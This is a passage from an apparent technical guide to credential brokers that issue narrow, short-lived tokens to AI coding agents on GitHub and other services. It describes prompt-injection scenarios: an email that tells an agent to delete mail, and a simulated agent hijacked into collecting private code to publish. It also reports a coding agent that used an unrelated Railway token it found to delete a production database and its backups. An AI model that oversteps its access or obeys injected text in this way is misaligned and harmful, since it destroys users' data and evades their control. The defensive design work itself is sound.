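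| App installation token | The app's | Those where someone has installed the app, or fewer | Fine-grained permissions | After an hour |
| Workflow token | The workflow's | The one that contains the workflow | Permissions set in the workflow file | When the job ends |

All four types can merge if they have permission to push, so switching types doesn't solve the problem with "Contents" write access. The type mainly affects how many repositories a mistake can reach and how long a stolen token works.

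Classic tokens are the worst choice. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens wherever they work, and organisations can block classic tokens from their repositories. Fine-grained tokens are a good choice for one developer with one agent, and an organisation can require approval for each token before it can access anything private. They suit a broker less well, because a user can create only 50, and a broker that creates a new token for every task would soon reach that limit. GitHub recommends GitHub Apps for automation.

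The one advantage of personal tokens over installation tokens is that they can never do more than their owner can. Suppose a trainee who can only read the billing repository asks the agent to change it. GitHub would reject the push if the agent used the trainee's personal token. If the agent used an installation token with "Contents" write, GitHub would accept the push, because only the app's permissions count. The trainee would have used the agent to get around their own limits, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem with the app in place of the compiler.

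A broker can avoid this by checking the person's access before it issues the token. GitHub has an endpoint that returns a user's role in a repository and requires only read access to "Metadata". Alternatively, the app can use a user access token, which lets it act on behalf of a person who has authorised it. Requests then succeed only if both the person and the app have permission.

GitHub creates the workflow token automatically for each job in a workflow, so it's useful mainly for agents that run on GitHub's own machines. According to the newsletter Main Branch, developers who ran Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, in a workflow used to create a personal token, store it as a secret and remember to replace it. The agent can now use the workflow token if the developer adds one permission to the workflow file. This removes a long-lived credential that someone could steal.

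The workflow file sets the token's permissions, so an agent that can edit that file on its branch may be able to give its next run more authority than this one. It could obtain "Contents" write this way, but not "Administration", which GitHub doesn't offer to workflow tokens. This is another reason to withhold "Workflows" write from an agent that runs in a workflow.

### Pushing to a fork instead

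A team can separate pushing from merging by using two repositories, though no set of permissions on one repository does this. A fork is a copy of a repository that stays linked to the original, so someone can push changes to the copy and open a pull request to the original. Open-source projects have long accepted changes this way from people without write permission to the project.

For the billing agent, the team could create a fork named billing-agent in the same organisation. GitHub supports pull requests between two repositories with the same owner. The broker would then use two tokens:

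- The first has "Contents" write and covers only billing-agent. The agent uses it to push its branch.
- The second has "Pull requests" write and "Contents" read. The agent uses it to open the pull request in billing. It may also have to cover billing-agent so that GitHub can read the branch there, which is harmless because it can't write code in either repository.

Neither token can merge into billing, since that requires "Contents" write on billing itself. A single token with all these permissions on both repositories would remove that restriction, because its write permission would apply to billing too. A person should create the fork in advance so that the agent never needs permission to create repositories.

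The arrangement can also help with auto-merge, which GitHub switches off if the agent pushes from an account without write access to billing. Workflows triggered by a pull request from a fork normally run without the repository's stored secrets, so the agent's code can't read them. But tests that need those secrets will fail until a colleague runs them another way.

Private repositories make forks harder to use. GitHub doesn't allow forks of a private repository by default, and enabling them requires "Administration" write permission. Each fork is another complete copy of the company's code to protect. If the fork belongs to an account set up for the agent, removing that account as a collaborator on the original repository deletes the fork, along with any unmerged work in it. Agents that share a fork can also overwrite each other's branches, because "Contents" write permission covers every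 branch in the fork.

Each type of token brings further limits:

- **Classic personal tokens** work with forks of both public and private repositories. But if the owner is the developer with forty repositories, the agent can still merge into billing and the other 39. The team can avoid this with a separate account that owns the fork and can only read billing, since even a broad scope then won't allow a merge.
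- **Fine-grained personal tokens** each cover a single owner. If the fork is in a developer's personal account and billing belongs to the company, the agent needs two tokens. These tokens also can't contribute to a public repository if the user isn't a member. GitHub (2022) planned to remove this limitation when it introduced them, but it's still on GitHub's list of gaps.
- **Installation tokens** work only where someone has installed the app. That is easy within one company, but an agent that contributes to other people's projects would need each project's owner to install it.
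- **Workflow tokens** cover only the repository that contains the workflow, so one from billing can't push to the fork.

An agent that contributes to strangers' public projects may have to use a classic token, the type GitHub considers least secure. A separate account with access to nothing else makes this much safer, but an attacker who steals the token can still post publicly under the agent's name.

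For a private repository like billing, a fork makes sense if the organisation already allows private forks and the tests can run without secrets. Otherwise the team has to give the agent "Contents" write access to the original repository and prevent merging some other way, such as with a ruleset on main or a filter in the broker.

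## Choosing the smallest grant on other services

A coding agent may also have to write to services other than GitHub, for example to post in a chat channel, book a meeting or upload a file to cloud storage. Scopes differ a lot between services, but the same procedure works wherever the provider publishes which scopes allow which operations:

1. List the operations the task needs. This is the set T.
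2. For each operation, look up every scope that allows it.
3. Find the combinations of scopes that cover all of T. These are the sufficient grants.
4. Work out the footprint of each sufficient grant, and discard any grant that allows everything another one allows and more.
5. Look for administrative operations in what remains.

Google lists the scopes that allow each method (its name for an operation), and any one of them is enough. Microsoft publishes a similar list for Graph, its interface to mail, documents and user accounts. On Slack, a workplace chat service, a response header lists the scopes a method accepts, according to Slack's *Legacy OAuth scopes*. Xu counted 23,603 Google methods that require a scope. Of these, 46% accept more than one, and one method accepts 73.

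More than one grant can be sufficient for the same set of operations. Suppose scope a or scope b allows one operation, and scope b or scope c allows another. Then b alone is sufficient, and so are a and c together. The grant with fewer scopes isn't necessarily the smaller one, because b might also allow many other operations. If an operation needs two scopes at once, as editing a workflow file on GitHub does, the pair counts as a single alternative.

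### An example from Microsoft Graph

In one of Xu's examples, an agent has to list and create a company's OAuth permission grants, which are records that let an application act for the company's users. T therefore contains two operations.

Two permissions remain after the first four steps. The task needs only two operations, but Directory.ReadWrite.All allows 355 and DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All allows 11. Most people would choose the narrower permission, even though it allows at least one operation that the broader one doesn't. Microsoft's risk rating wouldn't help them choose, because it puts both permissions at level 4, the highest.

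The fifth step is a bigger problem because the task itself is administrative. An agent that can create permission grants can give an application access to more of the company's data, much as an agent with "Administration" on GitHub can add a collaborator. The narrow permission doesn't prevent this. A cautious designer would let the agent list the grants and leave creating them to a person.

### Why there may be no smallest grant

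With A(F) again standing for the footprint of a grant F, two more terms have exact definitions:

- F is a **minimal sufficient grant** if it is sufficient and no sufficient grant G has A(G) ⊊ A(F). In other words, no other grant does the job with only part of F's authority.
- An **antichain** is a set of grants in which none contains another. For any two members F and G, A(F) ⊄ A(G) and A(G) ⊄ A(F).

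If grants with identical footprints count as one, no minimal sufficient grant for a task can contain another, because the larger one wouldn't be minimal. The minimal sufficient grants therefore form an antichain. The task has a smallest grant only if this antichain has exactly one member, and that member is the smallest grant.

Suppose a task only needs to read a file. One scope allows reading and deleting, and another allows reading, renaming and sharing. Both are minimal. The first allows fewer operations, but someone worried about losing the file would choose the second.

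Real services have the same problem. The table shows two of Xu's examples, each with two minimal sufficient grants. BigQuery is Google's service for analysing large datasets, and an application registration is the record that identifies a program to Microsoft.

| Task | Minimal sufficient grant | Operations allowed | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read BigQuery project metadata | bigquery | 286 | 144 |
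| Read BigQuery project metadata | cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 61 |
| Manage application registrations | Application.ReadWrite.All | 243 | 153 |
| Manage application registrations | AppRegistration.Create and Directory.Read.All | 297 | 20 |

The bigquery scope reaches 10 Google services, and cloud-platform.read-only reaches 27. A company that fears a leak might prefer bigquery, while one that fears damage to its data might prefer cloud-platform.read-only. Xu counts 61 changes under the latter, which looks odd for a scope named "read-only", but some may be harmless because Xu infers changes mainly from the type of web request.

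To find out how common such cases are, Xu generated tasks from the two companies' published tables, which cover 23,852 Google methods and 22,305 Graph entries. Each Google task includes all the methods for one kind of resource, and each Graph task groups operations with similar addresses. Of 2,822 Google tasks, 3.2% had no unique minimum. On Graph, the figure was 29.8% when an app acts for a work user, 30.7% when it acts as itself and 33.3% for personal accounts, though the last is based on only 24 tasks. Xu relates the difference to Google's finer scopes.

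The rates describe the tables, not agents observed doing these tasks, so a company whose agents mostly read calendars could meet the problem far more or less often. The problem arises in the same way however common it is, and the difference between grants can be large. One minimal grant for editing a Microsoft Teams channel message allows 6 operations, and another allows 265. For managing projects on Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, one minimal grant allows 248 operations and another allows 12,247.

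If a designer ranks the candidates by a single measure, the order depends on which measure is used. Xu tried four: operations allowed, changes allowed, services reached, and whether the grant reaches anything administrative. At least two of these gave opposite rankings for 28.7% of the competing pairs on Google, and for 15.7% to 23.4% on Graph's two larger sets of tasks. The expected-loss sum from earlier is a better guide because it weights each operation by the damage it could do, but someone still has to estimate the damage.

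The service's owner could remove the dilemma by adding a scope that allows only the operations shared by the competing grants, which always include those the task needs. A broker that checks every request can get the same result without a new scope by holding either credential itself and forwarding only the operations in T.

### Letting a model choose

A broker could also leave the choice to the agent's model. Xu tested six frontier models from different companies on this, in two ways.

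In one test, Xu gave each model all the minimal grants for a task and had it pick one. The models made 1,176 choices over 98 sets of grants. Given only the permission names, they picked the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time and the one with the most 20.6% of the time. When Xu also gave them the number of operations each grant allowed, they picked the one with the fewest 79.9% of the time.

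In the other test, Xu mixed minimal grants with larger ones and asked the models to pick the grant that gave the least additional authority. They picked a minimal grant, the usual standard, in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the one they picked on all four measures and better on at least one. This can happen even when both grants are minimal, because a grant with 265 operations does not contain a grant with 6 if any of the 6 is missing from it.

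The models weren't consistent either. When Xu repeated the same question five times with some randomness in the answers, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 73.7% of cases. These were multiple-choice questions, so they don't measure how often an agent asks for too much when it writes its own request. The results still suggest that a designer should settle the choice once, in the broker's rules. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. The approver should probably see the numbers of operations too, since they helped the models so much.

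### Computing a grant from a plan

The procedure needs a list of operations, which an agent's plan can supply. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a broker that computes permissions this way. The agent starts with no permissions and submits the calls it intends to make. A solver works out which scopes those calls need, and the user approves any new ones for one operation, for the session or permanently. The broker then checks each call against the approved scopes and adds the real credential.

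The solver treats the choice as an optimisation problem. Let x(s) be 1 if the grant includes scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and let cost(s) be the number of operations that s allows. The solver then minimises

Σ cost(s) × x(s), taken over every scope s

on the condition that the grant covers every planned call. Simply taking the narrowest scope for each call could miss the best combination, because one scope may cover several calls. On Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be reached by more than one route through the hierarchy of scopes. In practice the simple approach may be good enough. Xu tried it on 23,448 synthetic Google workflows, and it ended with the minimum for the whole workflow in at least 98.8% of them.

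The sum counts shared operations twice, so it can exceed the size of the footprint. If two scopes each allow 30 operations and have 29 in common, their sum is 60 but together they allow only 31. The solver would instead choose a single scope that allows 50. The sum also ignores which data a scope reaches. On Google Calendar, the scope for reading public events allows more methods than the one for reading events in general, so the solver ranks the scope that can expose private events as smaller. Developers can replace this measure with their own, and a broker's designer should at least give administrative operations a very high weight. The solver also returns only one answer, so the user never sees the other members of an antichain.

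Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, with requests written by a language model. For comparison, they asked models to choose the scopes from the same plan and table. Commercial models from 2025 matched the solver's result in 70% to 83% of cases, and open-weight models in 20% to 34%. The comparison treats the solver's answer as correct, so no model could score higher than the solver, but the gap between the two groups is still informative. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the time a task took. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it required confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was.

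Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to compare the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the actions they offered, and found that six connectors requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions let it change and delete email, although its interface offered only reading.

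MiniScope can catch an injected instruction that requires a new scope. If an agent with read access follows an instruction in an email to delete a message, the user sees a request for permission to delete. But if the agent already has permission to send messages, MiniScope doesn't stop it from sending one to the wrong person.

### Limiting the recipient and the amount

*Beyond OAuth* mainly criticizes this weakness and argues that finer scopes can't fix it. A bank could offer a scope for transfers up to $500, but it would need a different scope for each combination of limit and recipient. Some values also aren't known when the user grants the permission. For example, an agent asked to pay a quarter of a credit card balance has to look up the balance before it knows the amount. The Rich Authorization Requests standard lets a permission include exact values, but then each call needs its own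 permission.

The paper proposes a scheme called PAuth, in which the user's task itself serves as the authorisation. Suppose the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi card balance from a Chase account, if the balance is over $1,000:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive it.
2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program in a restricted language. An ordinary program then extracts the one call that Chase should expect, a transfer to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four, with the condition on the balance. The paper calls this a slice.
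3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", a record of the value and where it came from.
4. The agent requests a transfer and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, calculates that the amount should be $300, and accepts the transfer only if it matches. If the agent asks for $301, or names another recipient, Chase asks the user.

Chase's model receives only the task and the list of available tools, so a malicious web page that the agent reads later can't influence the slice.

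The evaluation used 100 tasks in banking, chat, office work, travel and shopping, and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing a recipient. PAuth allowed all 100 tasks without asking the user when they were reworded to include every detail. With the original wording, it allowed 71 and asked the user about the other 29. It referred all 634 wrong calls to the user for a decision. According to the paper, the tasks were favourable to PAuth because most were unambiguous and complete. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038, which each service involved has to pay separately.

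Surapani and colleagues object that a task's text can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt could request a broader slice than the user intended. The paper requires users to review the text carefully before signing it, which may be optimistic for a long task. It also argues that a mistranslation will nearly always cause an unnecessary question and very rarely a wrong approval, because a faulty rule would have to match the wrong call by accident. This is plausible for account numbers but less convincing if the model misreads the task in the same way as the agent.

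PAuth suits payments much better than code. Nobody can calculate the text of a bug fix from the instruction to fix a date-parsing bug, so the expected call would contain a placeholder that no actual value matches, and a person would have to approve every commit. A more practical rule for the billing agent would specify the repository and target branch and leave the code to reviewers. *Beyond OAuth* also suggests a version for services that don't adopt the scheme, in which a trusted proxy holds the OAuth tokens and does the checking, as a credential broker would.

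### How far a broker can narrow a token

After choosing a grant, the broker needs a token limited to that grant, which only some services can issue.

Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, is among the most flexible. A program there can temporarily take on a role, which is a named set of permissions. According to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, the broker can attach a session policy when it requests the temporary credentials, and the session then has only the permissions that appear in both:

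A(session) = A(role) ∩ A(session policy)

In AWS's example, a role can list, read, write and delete files in one storage area. The session policy allows only listing, reading and writing, so the session can't delete files. A mistake in the session policy can't give the agent more access than the role's policy allows. But writing may include replacing existing files, so a team that removes deletion to protect its data should also keep old versions.

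AWS limits a session policy to 2,048 characters, so one that lists files individually, at 50 characters each, has room for fewer than 40. The formula also has an exception when a storage area's own policy names the session itself. AWS adds the permissions from that policy afterwards, and the session policy doesn't limit them.

Google has a similar mechanism, the Credential Access Boundary, but only for Cloud Storage. Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential* explains that a boundary can restrict a token to one bucket (a container for files), to the permissions of a chosen role, and to files whose names start with a given prefix. Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview* gives the example of a company whose service account can reach every customer's bucket, but which gives each customer a token for only one. Usually, a "token broker" holds the powerful credential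 and passes narrowed tokens to the program that needs them. For its other cloud services, Google recommends several service accounts with different roles, so the broker must choose among accounts set up in advance.

According to Slack's *Installing via OAuth authorization code flow*, if a user reinstalls an app with different scopes, the token carries both the old and the new ones. Removing a scope requires revoking the whole token, so a broker can't derive a narrow token from a broad one for a single task. It can use separate apps instead, perhaps one that only reads channels and another that only posts. Slack's tokens also don't expire unless the developer exchanges them for expiring ones.

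Even the posting app would have more authority than most tasks need, because Slack's standard permission to send messages typically lets an app message anyone in the workspace, as Zhu and colleagues note. Slack once experimented with narrower permissions, and its *OAuth flow changes for workspace token preview apps* (2018) includes an example in which a user approves posting in a single public channel.

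A broker can't limit tokens by operation on Railway, a service that runs companies' applications and databases. According to Railway's *Public API*, an account token allows anything its owner can do, in every workspace. A workspace token gives access to all of one workspace's resources, and a project token gives access to one environment, such as the test version of an application. The choice of token therefore limits where an agent can act, but the agent may still be able to delete things there. Railway's *Access groups* warns that hiding projects from people doesn't change what a workspace token can reach.

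According to the AI Incident Database, in April 2026 a coding agent found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses.

Railway checks scopes on tokens issued through OAuth, and *Scopes and user consent* explains that the user can select which workspaces or projects an application may reach. But a Railway employee confirms in the forum thread *API token cannot perform service delete* that personal tokens bypass the scope check. Because a token inherits its owner's role, a reply in the thread *API token read only access* suggests creating a user with a lesser role, such as "deployer", and giving the broker that user's token. If no role is narrow enough for the task, the broker has to keep the token away from the agent and refuse the unwanted operations itself.

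## Deciding on a request and issuing a short-lived token

Unlike Railway, GitHub lets a broker create a token for one repository and a few chosen permissions, so the broker can issue a new one for each task. For the billing agent, the process has seven steps:

1. The platform that runs the agent gives the session a signed statement of its identity.
2. The agent sends this statement to the broker and asks for write access to "Contents" and "Pull requests" on billing.
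3. The broker checks the signature and compares the request with its policy.
4. If the policy allows the request, the broker asks GitHub for a token with exactly that access.
5. The broker records the decision and gives the token to the agent.
6. The agent uses the token to push its branch and open the pull request.
7. The broker revokes the token when the task ends. If it fails to, the token expires an hour after GitHub issued it.

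The identity statement replaces a password, so the agent has no long-lived secret for a thief to copy. Octo STS, an open-source broker for GitHub, accepts such statements from cloud providers and from GitHub's own workflows, according to Chainguard's *Octo STS FAQ*. But the statement only shows which agent is making the request. An agent following an injected instruction still has the same identity, so the policy has to be safe even if the agent is hijacked.

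Hartman splits the broker's work between two programs. The first decides whether to approve each request, without handling credentials. The second handles credentials and acts only on decisions the first has signed. An attacker who breaks into the first program can approve any request but can't steal the stored key.

### A policy for the billing agent

The policy can be short, because it lists only what the agent may have:

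```yaml
default: deny

grants:
  - name: propose-fix
    agent: billing-fixer         # exact identity, no wildcards
    requester_role: write        # role of the person who set the task
    repository_ids: [48213377]   # billing
    permissions:
      contents: write
      pull_requests: write
    max_tokens_per_task: 3
    revoke: at_task_end
```

The broker denies "Workflows", "Administration" and the other 39 repositories because they aren't on the list. If GitHub introduces a new permission, the broker will deny that too until someone adds it. The line about the requester's role stops a trainee with read-only access from using the agent to push code. The policy still lets the agent merge, because "Contents" write also allows merging, so the team needs a ruleset or a filter to prevent it.

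The policy identifies the repository by its numeric ID because a name can later pass to a different repository. GitHub recommends using these IDs in anything an app stores about users, repositories or organisations. According to Chainguard, GitHub's identity statements for workflows include numeric IDs by default for repositories created after 15 July 2026, and owners of older repositories can opt in.

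The policy should also specify the agent's exact identity, for a similar reason. The demonstration policy in Etsy's *github-app-sts*, another open-source broker, accepts a workflow from any repository in the organisation. That is reasonable for read access to shared code. If the billing policy did the same, an attacker who took over a workflow in the company's least important repository could get a token to push to billing.

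A designer also has to decide where to keep the policy. Octo STS reads each policy from a file in the repository the policy governs, usually on the default branch. An agent with "Contents" write could merge a change to that file and then request whatever the new version allows. *octo-sts* (2026), the project's documentation, recommends protecting the default branch with required reviews, which would prevent this. A safer choice is to keep the policy in a separate repository that the agent's token doesn't cover. Etsy's broker supports this for organisation-wide policies, and it doesn't let a policy in an ordinary repository grant permissions over the organisation.

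### How GitHub issues an installation token

To get a token, the broker needs a GitHub App that someone has installed in the organisation, and the app's private key. GitHub describes the procedure:

1. The broker writes a short statement that identifies the app and signs it with the private key. This is a JSON Web Token, a common format for signed claims.
2. It looks up the installation ID, the number that GitHub gives to the app's installation in one organisation.
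3. It sends the signed statement to that installation's token endpoint, along with the repositories and permissions it wants.
4. GitHub returns the token, its expiry time, its permissions and, where applicable, its repositories.

For the billing agent, the body of the request is:

```json
{
  "repository_ids": [48213377],
  "permissions": {
    "contents": "write",
    "pull_requests": "write"
  }
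}
```

A request can list up to 500 repositories. GitHub never issues a token that covers a repository outside the installation or grants a permission the app lacks. The broker can't set a token lifetime shorter than an hour.

Both lists are optional, but leaving them out is dangerous. According to GitHub, a token covers every repository in the installation if the request names none, and has every permission granted to the app if the request lists none. If the company has installed an app with "Administration" write permission on all forty repositories, and a request has an empty body, GitHub returns a normal success response with a token that can delete all forty.

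This mistake is easy to make and hard to notice, because a misspelt field in the policy or an unset variable could leave a list out and the agent would still open its pull request normally. zizmor, a tool that checks GitHub workflows for security problems, rates workflow steps as high severity if they create an app token without listing any permissions. Ellipsis, a commercial product that runs coding agents in sandboxes and gives each session its own token, has the same default. According to Ellipsis' *Permissions*, the token covers only the repositories in the sandbox, but it has all of the installation's permissions unless the customer's configuration reduces them.

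A broker should therefore refuse to send a request in which either list is missing or empty. It should also compare GitHub's response with the policy before giving the agent the token, and revoke the token if it grants more than the policy allows. The comparison has to allow for read access to "Metadata", which GitHub adds automatically.

The broker should treat the token as an opaque string, as GitHub (2026) advises, and not check its length or format. In April 2026 GitHub began replacing its 40-character installation tokens with ones of about 520 characters. A team that removes tokens from its logs by searching for the old pattern should update the search, since it may miss the new ones.

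### Keeping administrative permissions out of the app

Checks in the broker's code can fail, so the app should not have administrative permissions. GitHub then can't issue a token with those permissions, whatever the broker requests. A programming error, a bad policy or an attacker who gets into the deciding program could still produce a token to push code to the wrong repository, but not one to delete it. The company can reduce that risk by installing the app only on repositories where agents work.

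A shared app can't be this narrow, because it has to suit every customer. Octo STS's public app requests write access to an organisation's administration settings, members and custom roles, among other permissions. *octo-sts* attributes this to a limitation of GitHub Apps and says that the tokens it issues carry only the permissions in the customer's policies, apart from the read access it needs to fetch those policies. This protects the customer only if the policies and the software are correct. A company that registers its own app without administrative permissions doesn't have to rely on either to withhold them.

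Companies that need agents for administrative work, such as adding new staff to repositories, can register a second app for it. Etsy's broker supports several apps with different permissions, including one that can only read policy files. A second app means another private key to protect, another installation to approve and another policy to maintain. A broker process that holds both keys could also use the wrong app by mistake, so the administrative key should be in a separate process that requires a person's approval.

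The second app isn't worth the trouble for a team that adds a collaborator twice a year, and a person can do that on GitHub's website. The app makes more sense for a company that changes access every day, which could suspend the installation when it isn't in use.

Adding the "Administration" permission to the existing app raises the possible damage from every broker error, including errors during ordinary bug fixes, even though it looks easier. One small safeguard is that, according to GitHub, existing installations don't receive a newly added permission until the account's owner approves it.

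### Three ways to deliver access

A broker doesn't have to give the agent a new token. Hartman's draft compares three models of delivery:

| Model | What the agent holds | What limits the damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | No credential for the service | The proxy can refuse any request | Agents can't work if the proxy fails |
| Minted token | A short-lived token with narrow scope | The token's scope and lifetime | A thief can copy the token |
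| Long-lived credential, revoked afterwards | The real credential | Revocation after the task | The credential stays valid if revocation fails |

Hartman prefers minted tokens and wants each one bound to a cryptographic key that the agent holds, so that a stolen token is useless without the key. His design uses the proxy mainly to add this protection for services that don't offer it. GitHub's installation tokens aren't bound to a key this way.

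A stronger reason to use a proxy for the billing agent is that the proxy can refuse requests to merge. The broker has to keep the minted token and forward the agent's requests itself unless a ruleset protects main or the agent pushes to a fork.

Hartman discourages giving an agent a long-lived credential and reserves this for older services that support nothing else. Revoking a powerful credential doesn't help much, since it can't restore a deleted database like PocketOS's. A proxy also works with older services, so convenience is about the only reason to prefer a long-lived credential.

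The document is still an individual Internet-Draft, and Hartman appears not to have updated it since the first version, dated 29 March 2026. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026), a later individual draft, partly overlaps with it. Sweeney combines existing standards to keep OAuth tokens away from agents and to revoke delegated access immediately, including access that an agent has passed on. That draft expires in January 2027.

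### Requests that exceed the policy

Suppose the billing agent requests "Workflows" write as well as the two permissions it needs. If the policy doesn't allow every permission requested, the broker can refuse the whole request, issue a token for only the allowed ones, or ask a person to decide.

Narrowing the request lets the agent continue its task. The date fix doesn't touch any workflow files, so a token with the other two permissions is enough, and the agent's excessive request does no harm. A refusal would interrupt a task the agent could have completed, and might lead it to look for another credential.

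If a broker grants less access than an agent requested without telling it, the agent can fail later in a confusing way. *Credential Broker & Token Vending*, which describes a working GitHub broker on a small cluster, gives the example of an agent that requests write access but receives read access. The agent starts work, and GitHub rejects its first write. The broker it describes refuses the whole request if any part exceeds what the agent is allowed, so the agent or its developer learns about the mismatch before the work begins.

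This is mainly an argument against narrowing the token silently. A broker could issue the narrower token and list the permissions it left out, but a language model might ignore the list. Refusal is more reliable, and the broker can make it less disruptive by explaining it. Parkinson and colleagues propose that the broker give the cause of each refusal and any less powerful alternative. If the broker tells the billing agent that "Workflows" isn't allowed but the propose-fix grant is available, the agent can make a correct request straight away.

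With Octo STS, the agent names a policy instead of listing permissions, and the broker either issues a token with that policy's permissions or refuses. The billing agent would ask for propose-fix. Someone has to write a policy for each kind of task, which is practical for bug fixes but less so for an agent whose work changes every day.

### Asking a person

Requests outside the usual policy sometimes have a good reason. The date-parsing bug might turn out to be in a library that the company keeps in another repository. Hartman proposes three tiers of approval:

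- The broker automatically approves low-risk requests that an administrator has authorised in advance and that fit the agent's usual behaviour.
- For moderate risks, it sends a notification to a person and denies the request if nobody answers within a set time, five minutes by default.
- For destructive or administrative requests, the approver must also confirm their identity with a strong second factor, such as a hardware security key.

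In the billing example, the broker would approve propose-fix automatically and ask a person about reading the library. Requests to delete a repository would fall into the highest tier, but an approver can't grant them by mistake if the app lacks the "Administration" permission. For an agent that never needs to delete repositories, withholding that permission seems better than relying on an approver.

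The notification should go to someone who knows what the agent is for. Hartman suggests the agent's owner or the team responsible for it, not a general queue. The draft is less convincing on what this person should see. It doesn't let the deciding program consider the agent's stated reason for a request, because a hijacked agent could write a persuasive one, and it concludes that false justifications therefore pose no risk. But the notification shows that reason to the human approver, who may well be persuaded by it. Parkinson and colleagues recommend building the explanation from facts the broker already holds, such as the task and the permissions requested.

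Approvers also get tired. Approvers accepted 93% of one coding agent's requests. If they approved at that rate without reading the requests, they would stop only 7 of every 100 malicious ones. Hartman's countermeasures include limiting how often an agent can ask, imposing a pause after several approvals in a row, and occasionally presenting a harmless request as suspicious to check that the approver is paying attention. He accepts that technical controls can't fully solve the problem.

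Asking less often is probably more effective. If twenty bug fixes a day each produced three prompts, someone would have to make sixty decisions a day, nearly all of them obvious. If a policy allowed ordinary fixes without a prompt and always refused administrative requests, the same person might see only a few unusual requests a week and have time to consider each one.

### Elastic least privilege

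The scheme that Parkinson and colleagues propose in their October 2026 paper gives the agent a reason to ask for less. The agent has a budget that refills over time, and any access beyond its basic permissions costs units for every minute it holds them. The cost per minute is

s × Σ h(g) × w(g), taken over every extra grant g

The weight w(g) is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h(g) starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The multiplier s depends on how many of three things are present in the session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to make changes or send data out. It is 1.5 when one is present and 3 when two are. The broker refuses any request that would add the third, even if the agent has enough budget left.

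In one example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It can already read public bug reports, which count as untrusted input, so the charge for reading the code is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. Adding write access raises the rate to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units per minute, because the agent can then publish something. In a simulation, the agent reads for six minutes and then requests write access for another six. The second request raises the rate slightly, from 12 to 14, and the total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Requesting both at the start and holding them for twenty minutes would have brought the total to 240.

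In another simulation, the agent receives an injected instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository per minute and gets access to eight before the ninth request exceeds its budget. The broker then sends the owner a single question covering 22 repositories. The owner never answers, the budget runs out, and the agent loses access to all eight. The agent also tries twice to open a pull request in a public repository, but the broker refuses because the session already contains untrusted input and sensitive data.

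Refusing that combination prevented the leak, while the budget only limited how much private code the agent could collect. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their budget limits exposure but not harm, because a disclosure can take seconds. They chose the numbers in their simulations to illustrate how the scheme behaves, so the results don't show that it works in practice. A language model has no built-in reason to save its budget, and nobody has tested whether showing it how much of the budget each request uses would change its choices. A hijacked agent could also use up the whole budget to block legitimate work.

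The rule about combinations could interfere with the billing agent, which reads bug reports from customers and code from a private repository. In the simulations, only writes to public repositories count as the third element, so the agent could still push its fix. If a designer counted every write, the agent would need an exception to push.

A team can adopt the most useful part, withholding write access until the agent needs it, without budgets or prices. The billing agent might spend forty minutes reading code and running tests, then five minutes pushing the result. The broker could issue a read-only token first and a write token when the agent is ready to push. If a malicious bug report hijacks the agent in the first forty minutes, the agent at least has to request a write token before it can change anything on GitHub, and the broker can check that request.

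### Expiry and revocation

Expiry needs no action from the broker, which makes it a good last resort. GitHub returns an error for any request that uses an expired token. To withdraw access sooner, the broker has to revoke the token.

According to GitHub, its revocation endpoint cancels the token that authenticates the call. The broker therefore needs its own copy of every token it may need to revoke, and an attacker who breaks into the broker could steal all the live ones. Leaving revocation to the agent would avoid this but wouldn't work if the agent were hijacked. If the broker acts as a proxy, it can stop forwarding the agent's requests. In an emergency, suspending the app's installation cuts off the app's access, but this affects every agent that depends on the installation.

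Changing the policy doesn't withdraw access either. Chainguard notes that tokens from Octo STS keep their original permissions until they expire. If an administrator removes the billing agent from the policy at 10:05, a token issued at 10:00 still works until 11:00 unless someone revokes it. Removing an agent should also revoke its live tokens.

Reusing tokens makes revocation harder. GitHub recommends that apps keep tokens and use them until they expire, which reduces the number of requests. The broker in *Credential Broker & Token Vending* stores tokens by repository and permissions and reuses one if it has more than five minutes left. Two agents with the same access could then receive the same token. Revoking it when one agent finishes would interrupt the other, and nobody could use the token to tell their actions apart in GitHub's records. A broker for agents should reuse tokens only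 within one session.

If a task takes more than an hour, the agent has to request another token, and the broker should repeat all its checks, including whether the task is still open. A thief who has copied only the token can't renew it, but a hijacked agent can keep requesting new ones, so short lifetimes give little protection against it unless the broker repeats these checks. The sample policy limits each task to three tokens for the same reason.

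### Exposure in repository-hours

Multiplying the number of repositories a token covers by the number of hours it stays valid gives a simple measure of exposure:

- A token for forty repositories that lasts a day has an exposure of 40 × 24 = 960 repository-hours.
- A token for billing that lasts an hour has an exposure of 1 × 1 = 1 repository-hour.
- If the broker revokes the billing token after twelve minutes, the exposure falls to 0.2 repository-hours.

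Restricting the token to one repository cuts the exposure by a factor of 40, and shortening its life to an hour cuts it by a further factor of 24. If the agent needs all three tokens that the policy allows, the exposure is at most 3 repository-hours, less than a third of one per cent of the original figure.

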